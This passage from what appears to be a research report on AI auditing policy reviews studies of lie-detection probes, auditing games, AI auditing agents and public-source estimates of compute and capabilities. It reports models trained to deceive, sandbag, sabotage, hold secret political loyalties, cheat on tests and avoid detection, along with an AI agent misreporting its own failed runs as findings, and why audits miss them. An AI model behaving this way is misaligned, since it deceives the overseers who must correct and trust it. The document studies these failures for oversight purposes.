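For lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used four models with public weights (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) that have 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public dataset. In each transcript, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city, and a separate instruction tells the model to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction. The researchers trained it on 100 to 3,000 labelled transcripts, and it had about 1,200 to 30,000 parameters.

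These are the average AUROC scores for the largest probe:

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, reply text only | 3,000 transcripts, text and word probabilities | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer added | 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
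| Average | 0.863 | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.981 |

An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90 on average, slightly below the 0.92 of an auditor with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and a hidden layer reached 0.98. Goyal and colleagues conclude that, on average, more data does not replace access, but the whole difference between the first two auditors comes from Qwen. The other three models average 0.910 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.905 with 100 transcripts and one layer, so for them thirty times the data did replace the hidden layer.

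The amount of data that access to a hidden layer can replace varies a lot between models. On Mistral, 180 transcripts with a hidden layer matched about 17 times as many without one (3,000). The ratio was about 30 on Gemma and higher still on Llama and Qwen. A regulator that set its access rules by testing one model could easily get them wrong for another.

The auditor without access to hidden layers could still see the word probabilities, which count as grey-box access. Using 1,000 transcripts with these probabilities scored 0.87, while using 3,000 with text alone scored 0.86, so the probabilities helped about as much as tripling the data. Reply text alone was far more revealing on Gemma than on Mistral.

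Nearly all the benefit of access to the model's internals came from the first hidden layer, the one nearest the output. That layer added 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. For this kind of audit, a developer could therefore share activations from one layer and withhold the rest, and the auditor would lose little.

Mistral was the exception, as deeper layers raised its score from 0.961 to 0.989. Much of that gain may come from how the researchers prepared the data, because they compressed the 5,120 numbers in each of Mistral's layers to 256 before passing them to the probe. As a check, they also ran logistic regression, a simple standard classifier, on the uncompressed layers. It scored 0.994 with one hidden layer and 0.997 with all of them, so the deeper layers added little.

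More computing made little difference. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger gained at most 0.035 at any level of access. Logistic regression did about as well as the best probes, so a more skilled analyst probably would have gained little on this task.

### New kinds of lie

A regulator will often need to catch kinds of lies for which it has no labelled examples. Goyal and colleagues tested the same probes, without retraining, on three other kinds, in which the model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question, picks a wrong answer to such a question, or misdescribes its own character. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones.

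The wrong answers were the hardest to detect. Auditors with full access scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, about chance, while auditors who had word probabilities but no hidden layers scored 0.57 and 0.56. Training probes that read hidden layers on 3,000 transcripts instead of 100 lowered their average score on new lies by 0.015 to 0.028, although it helped for some combinations of model and lie. The likely reason is that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive, which leaves traces inside the model, rather than lying in general.

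These results don't support giving analysts less access. Full access gave a higher score than reply text alone in all eight combinations of model and lie for which the study lists both. An analyst who has the hidden layers can always ignore them, so a lower score with more evidence is a failure of analysis, which better methods might fix. Larger probes improved scores on new lies by 0.03 on average.

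Access to a model's internals doesn't always help AI auditors either. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI agent searched medical models for planted biases. Three tools for looking inside the model all helped it find racial biases, but one of them, steering, lowered its recovery score for age biases by 0.21. In *AuditBench* (2026), the best black-box tools beat every white-box tool.

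### How far probe size stands in for labor

Goyal and colleagues define the resources in their grid narrowly. "Data" means queries or transcripts, and no auditor saw the target models' training data. "Full access" means reading activations, without changing the weights. The auditors had no company documents, deployment logs or internal evaluations, so the study did not measure how far queries could replace those. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs and synthetic data, and it is unclear whether the exchange rates from those tasks apply to frontier models.

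"Compute" is the weakest stand-in. A larger probe can learn a more complicated pattern, but unlike an AI analyst, it cannot think of a new test, choose its next query or notice that two answers conflict. The finding that more compute rarely helps is therefore poor evidence that more analytic labor would not help.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues came closer to testing labor in *Pando* (2026). They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. An AI agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others. Some agents also received the output of one tool for analyzing the model's internals.

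The best tool traced which facts had influenced each decision. It raised the agent's accuracy from 75.0% to 79.7% for models with no training in explaining themselves, and from 75.0% to 78.7% for models trained to give false explanations. Several other internal tools gave no reliable benefit. When the models explained themselves honestly, asking them why they had made a decision worked better (81.8%) than the best internal tool (79.4%). The tool's lead was about 10 points when agents saw only three decisions and shrank as they saw more, so here too queries could partly replace access.

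Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any such tool can raise the auditor's best possible accuracy. If the tool's output carries I nats of information about the model's next decision beyond what the auditor already has (one nat is about 1.44 bits), that accuracy rises by at most √(I/2). A tool that supplies 0.02 nats can add at most 10 percentage points.

They then had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, try to build a better auditor. It worked for about 25.5 hours, cost about $600 and tested 78 versions. Its best auditor was one or two points more accurate than the best existing tool, a gain mostly within the margin of error. The existing tool had added about four points to the accuracy achieved with queries alone. Claude Code discarded more than 45 ideas and found no new source of information in the model.

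On this evidence, a day of AI labor helped less than one good inspection of the model's internals. Stronger AI systems released since then might do better. But every auditor in the experiment had to work from randomly chosen queries, so none could use its labor to choose better ones.

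## Auditing games: human and AI auditors with different access

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a hidden property into a model, such as a secret goal, and a second group tries to discover it. The first group knows the answer, so it can score the second group's findings, which nobody can do in a real audit. Unlike Goyal and colleagues' probes, the auditors can form hypotheses and choose their own queries. When the auditors are AI systems, researchers can also rerun a game with more labor or different access, so these games are the closest available test of whether labor can replace access.

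### Four teams and a hidden objective

Much of the later work builds on a game from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden objective was to earn high scores from its reward model, the program that rates a model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the target acquired this objective. Researchers first trained it on text that included made-up documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favoring chocolate in recipes and penalizing advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases without admitting why. The auditors had to find the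 motive behind the odd behavior, which is harder than noticing the behavior.

*AuditBench* reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues note that auditors with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team limited to API access (queries through a programming interface) did not.

This result doesn't show how much the weights mattered, because the auditors who had them also had the training data, which contained the invented study. Only one team had neither, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky.

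The sparse autoencoder (SAE) used to look inside the model also depended on the planted documents. An SAE breaks a model's activations down into features that people can often label. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) mention in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that the SAE in the original game was trained on those documents. When Anthropic later gave the game to AI agents, they could win with an SAE trained on the documents but failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that an SAE trained on the documents may be a complicated way to search the training data, and say that earlier successes relied crucially on access to that data. So the training data probably did more than the weights to lead auditors to the objective, although the evidence for this comes from AI auditors rather than the human teams.

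Black-box methods also had some success. In one technique from the original study, the model continues a passage about an AI assistant instead of replying as the assistant. Sheshadri and colleagues report that this revealed information about the biases in 11.4% of samples. At that rate, 20 samples have a 91% chance of including at least one revealing answer. But the auditor needs control over the formatting that separates the user's words from the model's, which an ordinary chat window doesn't provide. The technique also failed almost completely on the copy of the game that Sheshadri and colleagues made with Llama 3.3 70B. On that copy, an SAE trained without the planted documents did have one feature that activated when the model exploited a bias, but the researchers don't know whether it would have led a team to the objective.

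### AI auditors on the same model

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested AI agents on the game, letting them chat with the model, inspect its internals and search its training data. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs. Agents often fixated on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

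Access stayed the same while the number of auditors grew, so this gain came from labor, but it is smaller than it looks. If runs with a 13% success rate were independent, four of them would include at least one success 43% of the time. Pooling many runs therefore did only about as well as four independent runs with a perfect judge to pick the right answer. Either the agents missed the same things or the pooling lost some correct answers, and a regulator with a thousand copies of one AI auditor would face both problems. Bricken and colleagues also developed and tested their agents on the same game, so the success rates may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

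Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and varied what it could access. Some agents had a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which starts as two copies of the target model. One copy learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the descriptions gradually capture more of the information in the activation.

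Agents with an NLA could identify the objective without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the reply, and read descriptions of this behavior as a known bias of reward models. Access to the weights can therefore partly substitute for access to the training data, at least when a model has learned from documents that describe its own behavior. But the method is fragile. Descriptions from an NLA applied to a later layer did not mention reward models, and NLA descriptions sometimes contain false details. SAEs did not reliably help at any level of data access.

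The auditors sometimes did worse with more data. Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training did better than agents that could search the data from every stage. Agents with all the data assumed that the problem had arisen late in training and mostly searched there. Agents with only the early text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. The agents with the full data could have run the same search, so in this case they needed a better search strategy.

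### Success rates by tool

*AuditBench* covers a much wider range of hidden behaviors. Each of its 56 target models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, has one of 14 behaviors, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote up to 25,000 tokens per investigation and then made ten guesses. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right, and they ran each combination of model and tools 16 times. The auditor could never search the training data.

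| What the AI auditor had besides ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, with its own prompts | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
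| Transcripts and summaries from Petri, another AI auditor | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message, and in text completion it continues raw text that has no chat formatting. Auditors gained nothing from these techniques when they wrote the prompts themselves. When a second AI model wrote and ran many varied prompts, the success rate rose from about 35% to between 52% and 58%. Access was the same in both cases, so the increase is good evidence that more AI labor can improve an audit.

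The five white-box tools helped much less. They helped most with models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On those models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, while text completion with a helper reached 86.6%. On models with the stronger training, the white-box tools lowered success by three to four percentage points. Steering towards honesty hurt the audits because it often made models admit to faults they did not have, which the auditors then investigated.

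The winning techniques are classed as black-box, but they need more access than the public gets through a normal chat window, so a regulator might still need the developer's cooperation to use them. Text completion also worked best on models that had learned from documents, probably because continuing raw text resembles their training, so part of its success may come from getting the models to reproduce that material.

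Neither labor nor access helped much on the 14 hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Auditors succeeded in 22.2% of runs across all tools, and no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat.

Some white-box audits failed because the auditor made poor use of what its tools revealed. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave only the answers the tests expected. The auditor saw SAE features related to competitive programming but went on to ask generic questions about puzzles and code. According to Anthropic's summary of *AuditBench*, agents often used a productive tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary conversation. Stronger auditors than Haiku 4.5 might get more from the same access.

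The scoring also suits a research benchmark better than a regulator. Every model had something to find, and the auditor could get nine guesses out of ten wrong without penalty. A regulator that published nine false accusations for every true one would soon lose its authority.

### Games that the auditors lost

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) penalised false accusations. Two of their five models sandbagged, meaning they performed worse on tests than they could. The other three were harmless but had odd habits that could arouse suspicion. A team of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and apply probes to the models' activations. They classified one model correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for coin tosses, because they flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the sandbaggers.

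The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on up to 16 correct answers. This time they classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, which exposed the one they had missed. But it also improved some harmless models, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. Time and access increased together, and only one team played, so the game can't be used to estimate how much extra time would make up for less access. The game does suggest a regulator able to train a model could remove sandbagging of this kind without first having to detect it.

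Secret loyalties were even harder for auditors with black-box access to detect. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models of three sizes to favor one politician, but only in conversations with users who held certain extreme views. Auditors who did not know the politician's name did not detect the loyalty with any of five techniques, even when they knew what kind of user triggered it. Auditors who knew the name detected it in at most 17% of samples. Automated audits with Petri could not reliably distinguish these models from ordinary ones.

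In principle, an auditor could try every combination of politician and trigger. With 500 politicians, 100 possible triggers and 20 conversations for each pair, that would take a million conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search prohibitively expensive, though cheaper AI labor would bring the cost down. The search might also fail. When they trained three more models on data in which the planted examples were rarer, the loyalty appeared in only 3 of 300 automated audits, and in all 3 the auditor already had the politician's name and the trigger.

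An AI system with access to the training data had a much easier job. Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from the training data of each of these three models and rated how concerning they were. When planted examples made up 12.5% of the data, they accounted for five of the seven conversations with the highest rating. At 6.25% they accounted for three of five, and at about 3% for one of three. These samples are tiny, and Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker could use data that looks innocent. Still, a few hundred training conversations gave auditors a lead that black-box testing had not, so access to training data looks like the binding constraint for this kind of fault.

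### Finding the evidence in a pile of transcripts

Auditors can also fail when they already have the evidence they need. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to escape detection, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An AI auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations with the models. A human researcher reviewed its reports and some of the transcripts, and correctly identified all five models within two hours.

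The AI auditor's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always described the incriminating transcripts correctly one at a time, but lost that evidence when it combined thousands of them. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. More conversations would not have prevented this loss, but better methods for summarising them might have removed the need for the human. The saboteurs were also harder to spot because the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do.

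AI help doesn't benefit all human auditors equally. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tried to provoke failures in AI systems, both with and without an AI assistant. Their average success rate was 4.0% without the assistant and 14.2% with it. Thirty people did better with the assistant, six did worse, and the other 35, about half the group, had no success either way.

### Behaviors that nobody planted

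Planted behaviors may be easier to find than real ones, because training a model on narrow examples can change a small, readable part of it, while a problem that arises during ordinary training may be more diffuse. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore looked at behaviors that researchers had not planted. Its AI investigator read models' replies to tens of thousands of prompts, picked out unexpected behavior, and changed the prompts to see what caused it. For example, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a function's outputs in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. A full investigation cost one or two dollars.

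The researchers then tested whether access to activations helped an AI auditor predict the effect of such changes. The auditor was given the original transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and some auditors could also use an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle (a model that answers questions about another model's activations). None of the tools improved the predictions of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to find better ways to use them without success. The tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that would change and the behavior, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

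An auditor with black-box access can run the changed prompt instead of predicting the result, so cheap labor and queries seem to be enough to find which part of a prompt triggers a behavior that someone has already noticed. Karvonen and colleagues did not test whether white-box tools help auditors notice such behaviors to begin with. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports a possible example of such help, in which an NLA's descriptions of Claude Mythos Preview's activations mentioned avoiding detection when the model cheated on a training task.

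Auditors may also need to find what in a model's training caused a behavior. Early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined several of these replies with an NLA, whose descriptions suggested that the model had wrongly inferred that the user's first language was not English. This led them to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. An outsider would have needed one of those unreleased checkpoints to see the behavior, and the training data to confirm the cause.

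## What can be inferred from public sources and ordinary model use

A frontier developer can keep a checkpoint secret, but satellites can photograph its data centers and anyone can query its products. Outside researchers use this evidence to estimate how much computing power developers have, how much went into particular models, and how capable those models are. Most of this work is finding documents, counting objects in photographs and combining numbers. AI systems can do more and more of it, so these estimates are the best argument that a regulator could learn a great deal without new access.

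### Data centers from satellite images and permits

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, estimates the capacity of individual data centers. Its *Methodology* describes how staff find sites through news, company announcements, social media and satellite images. AI data centers produce so much heat that most have rows of cooling units outside, usually near backup generators and an electrical substation. These features distinguish them from warehouses. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings by their resemblance to those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

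The next step is to estimate power from cooling. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, predicts how much heat a cooling unit can remove from its type, its size and its fans. Then

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is what the computers themselves draw. The overhead accounts for heat from other equipment, such as lighting and power supplies.

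An image of a Google data center in Omaha, for example, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts under standard industry assumptions.

Few estimates can be checked directly. Epoch has obtained the true cooling capacity for two sites, and its estimates were nearly perfect for both. Where it had some other reference value, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of that value. This range makes the method look more accurate than it is, because Epoch tuned the model on the same reference data. Epoch judges that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which is a better guide to their accuracy. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, this means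 the true value would be between 71 and 140 megawatts four times out of five.

In one of the larger mistakes, Epoch confused two types of cooling equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and initially calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Comparing several sources helps catch such errors. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

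Converting power into computing capacity adds more uncertainty. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used the cooling units on four buildings at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia to estimate 286 megawatts of IT power. They inferred which buildings were running from water vapor above a cooling tower and colored "ghosts" around moving fans, and which chips were inside from Huawei's chip sales, assuming a four-month delay before installation. They estimated that the operating chips were equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

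Epoch already uses AI tools for part of this work, searching local governments' permit databases. Most data centers need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may list the generators, the planned buildings and the owner. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on Epoch's own tasks. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. A regulator would still need some expertise of its own. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's public methodology does not explain in detail how to read satellite images, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its model privately.

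Epoch estimates that its list covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. More work could close part of that gap, because many of the missing sites are probably small and have attracted little attention. Some gaps would remain because Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external fans and can still hold tens of thousands of chips. Photographs also cannot show who is using the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from cloud companies, and the arrangement for any particular site is often secret.

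The US government is short of such data too. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that in November the Energy Information Administration proposed an annual survey of data centers of 1 megawatt or more, which would replace estimates of power use with figures from each facility. The survey would have about 1,400 filers. If the agency publishes enough of the results, researchers could test Epoch's method at far more sites than the few that have reference values today.

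### Training compute from hardware, spending and published clues

Legal duties can depend on how much computing a developer used to train a model. SB 53, for instance, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An outsider can estimate this amount from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × training time

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. If the developer has published the model's size and the amount of training text, there is a shortcut that needs no hardware data. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, so

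training compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, to check both formulas. The model has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the same as Meta's figure. Meta also reported using 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours. At the chip's peak speed for the number format Meta used (9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second) and an assumed utilization of 40%, the hardware formula gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about 16% above Meta's figure.

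So the arithmetic works, but it relied on inputs that Meta had supplied. For most closed models, outsiders have to guess the inputs, and spending is one clue. Epoch AI assumes that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. At that rate, a company that reports spending $13 billion on servers and networks has bought roughly half a gigawatt of capacity, though prices vary with the hardware and the deal. The company's accounts won't usually show how much of that capacity went into a single training run.

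AI labor makes it easy to search filings, interviews and technical talks for clues, which can narrow an estimate if someone has inadvertently revealed a number. It also makes it easy to repeat a calculation under thousands of different assumptions, but this only shows how wide the range should be.

### Capability trends from public benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. Developers improve their models so quickly that a benchmark often becomes too easy within months, which makes it hard to compare models from different years. If an old model was tested only on an easy benchmark and a new model only on a hard one, researchers can still compare them using a third model tested on both. The third model's two scores give a rough estimate of how much harder the second benchmark is.

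Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and with α at 1, a model one unit above it scores 73%. A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores, usually within seconds. Neither the release dates nor the amount of training compute enters the calculation.

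The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method on a different scale. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models trained to reason at length before answering, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. At 14 points a year, that interval covers about five and a half months of progress.

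Ho and colleagues also compared their capability scores with METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models that had both measures and held back the rest for validation. Capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85). That is a good fit for an index built from public scores, though both measures come from tests with clearly defined answers.

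Forecasts from the index have been less accurate. A forecast of 14 points a year from GPT-5's score in August 2025 gives about 168 in early November 2026. By then Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), so the forecast was about five months behind after fifteen months. Epoch AI tests for acceleration with four measures, including the index and the time horizon, so an anomaly in one is less likely to mislead its researchers.

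A regulator also has to know the limits of an ECI score. Developers can train for particular benchmarks and publish only their better results. Epoch reduces the effect of selective publication by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, but it cannot remove the effect of training for benchmarks. A single score also hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one with images. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have roughly equal ECI scores, but Astra scored 17 points lower on the work tasks that Hong describes. Epoch's separate index of cybersecurity benchmarks would be more relevant than the general one to an official worried about hacking.

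AI systems can collect scores, run tests and draw charts, but they are weaker at noticing when a test has gone wrong. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low, causing 22% of runs to return no answer, and then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. An agency that automated its benchmark work without checking the results might publish a similar error.

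### Hidden properties that queries can reveal

Outsiders can infer some of the facts a developer keeps secret about a model from the model's outputs. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) shows how to do this for the hidden dimension. The last layer of a language model turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token that could come next. The hidden dimension is the length of that list, and it is usually far smaller than the number of possible tokens. As a result, once an outsider has collected enough sets of scores from different prompts, each new set is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of sets needed to reach that point is the hidden dimension.

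Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, with under $20 of queries, and showed that the models had hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden dimension of the much larger GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI confirmed the results, so they are unusually well verified.

The method for recovering a model's hidden dimension is of limited use to a regulator today. The hidden dimension gives a model's width but not its number of layers, so it does not determine the total number of weights. The method also required information about token scores, which an ordinary chat window does not provide, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after learning of it. A developer that controls the interface can remove a source of evidence without breaking any promise about black-box access.

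A model's outputs can reveal some of its training data. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested how much of several books four commercial models would reproduce. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The researchers used different settings for each model, so these percentages are a poor guide to which model had memorised more.

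A model would not reproduce most of a novel word for word by chance, so the high percentages are strong evidence that the text was in the training data, though they don't show where the developer got its copy or whether it had permission. A low percentage is much weaker evidence that the text was absent, because a model may refuse to continue, as GPT-4.1 eventually did, or may have learned from the text without memorising it. This difference matters for safety as well as copyright. If a developer says its filters removed dangerous biology papers, a regulator might disprove the claim by getting the model to recite one, but couldn't confirm it even after thousands of failed attempts.

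More labor helps with these methods, and an AI system can supply it by checking thousands of documents against a model's output. But the methods all require a model that responds to queries.

### Models that only employees can use

In a January 2026 paper contrasting released products with internal ones, Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem for regulators. Officials may need to know a system's training compute, capabilities and uses to establish that a law covers it, but they may lack the power to demand this information until they have established that the law applies. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, for example, would let officials request code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

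A regulator can use public evidence of which companies have hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to make a short list of companies to question, though secret rental agreements may leave some gaps. New York's RAISE Act makes the list easier to compile by requiring large developers to register. But a regulator can't tell from the chips or the register which models a company is running, what they can do or what permissions they have.

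Officials' information about internal systems can soon be out of date. Public products tend to have version numbers and release dates, whereas a company can retrain an internal system every day, connect it to new tools, or split it into several variants. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and changes daily in February. By March it may be substantially more capable, although the company considered each change too small to report. SB 53 and RAISE also do not specify when internal use becomes "extensive" enough to trigger some of their duties. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers must provide detailed model reports only when they place a model on the market, so for purely internal models officials mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures.

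Even when outsiders know that a model exists, their estimates about it quickly become uncertain. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 without releasing it to the public. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated that its training took around 10²⁷ operations, reasoning from Anthropic's overall supply of computing power. This is a sensible starting point, but most of the inputs to such an estimate remain unknown.

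Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has chips equivalent to a million H100s. One training run might use 10% to 40% of them for 60 to 120 days, at 25% to 45% utilization. With Epoch's figure of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for an H100, the run would use between 2.6 × 10²⁶ and 3.7 × 10²⁷ operations. The highest estimate is 14 times the lowest, and 10²⁷ is near the middle on a logarithmic scale. The true value is unlikely to be at either extreme, since every guess would have to be wrong in the same direction.

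The whole estimated range is above 10²⁶ operations, so an official could be fairly confident that SB 53 covered Mythos Preview. The estimate is far less useful for explaining why the model was so capable. Greenblatt expected that larger or better pre-training was a substantial part of the reason, but 10²⁷ operations is roughly in line with the long-term trend in training compute. The public evidence is consistent with either an unusually large run or an ordinary run with better methods.

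Outsiders could not agree on how big the jump in capability was. Anthropic had calculated its own version of the ECI, partly from internal benchmarks, and published the results as a plot. For the blog post *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant had to extract the values from the image. The writer Ramez Naam used a Claude model to convert them to the public scale and found a less impressive jump, but at least one of the converted scores did not match Epoch's published figure. Better AI labor could have avoided that error, but rerunning Anthropic's internal benchmarks would still have required access to the model, which outsiders did not have.

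### Which regulatory questions public evidence can answer

| Question | Public evidence answers it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies could train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations? | Well | The threshold is low compared with the largest developers' capacity, so even large errors rarely change the answer |
| How does a released model compare with its rivals on general tasks? | Well | Anyone can test it, although developers may have trained for the benchmarks |
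| When will a large data center start operating? | Well, once construction is under way | Images show cooling units and generators going in, but plans can change |
| How much computing did one closed model's training use? | Partly | Outsiders must guess the number of chips, the training time and the utilization |
| Did the training data include a particular document? | Partly | Reciting it is strong evidence that it did, but failing to recite it proves little |
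| Is AI progress accelerating inside a company? | Partly, and late | Benchmarks measure models only after outsiders can test them |
| Which models do employees use, and with what permissions? | Hardly at all | Internal use produces no customers, reviews or public test results |
| What did the developer's own tests show on the day it approved a release? | Not at all, unless the developer discloses it | The results exist only in the company's files |

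In the top three rows, labor is the binding constraint. The images are for sale, many permits are online and anyone can query the products, yet Epoch's list still omits about half of the world's AI computing capacity. In the bottom two rows, access is the constraint, and many more analysts would mostly produce more detailed guesses. In the middle rows, either can be the constraint. A thorough search might find a closed model's training time in an engineer's conference talk, but if nobody has mentioned it publicly, one line from the developer's records would improve the estimate more than all the searching.

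## Company disclosures and what machine reading adds to them

New laws in California and the EU require developers to disclose some of what they know in reports that officials can read. Cheap AI labor can turn those reports into findings if they contain specific facts that someone can check, but it will produce little more than better summaries if they contain mostly assurances.

### What California and the EU require

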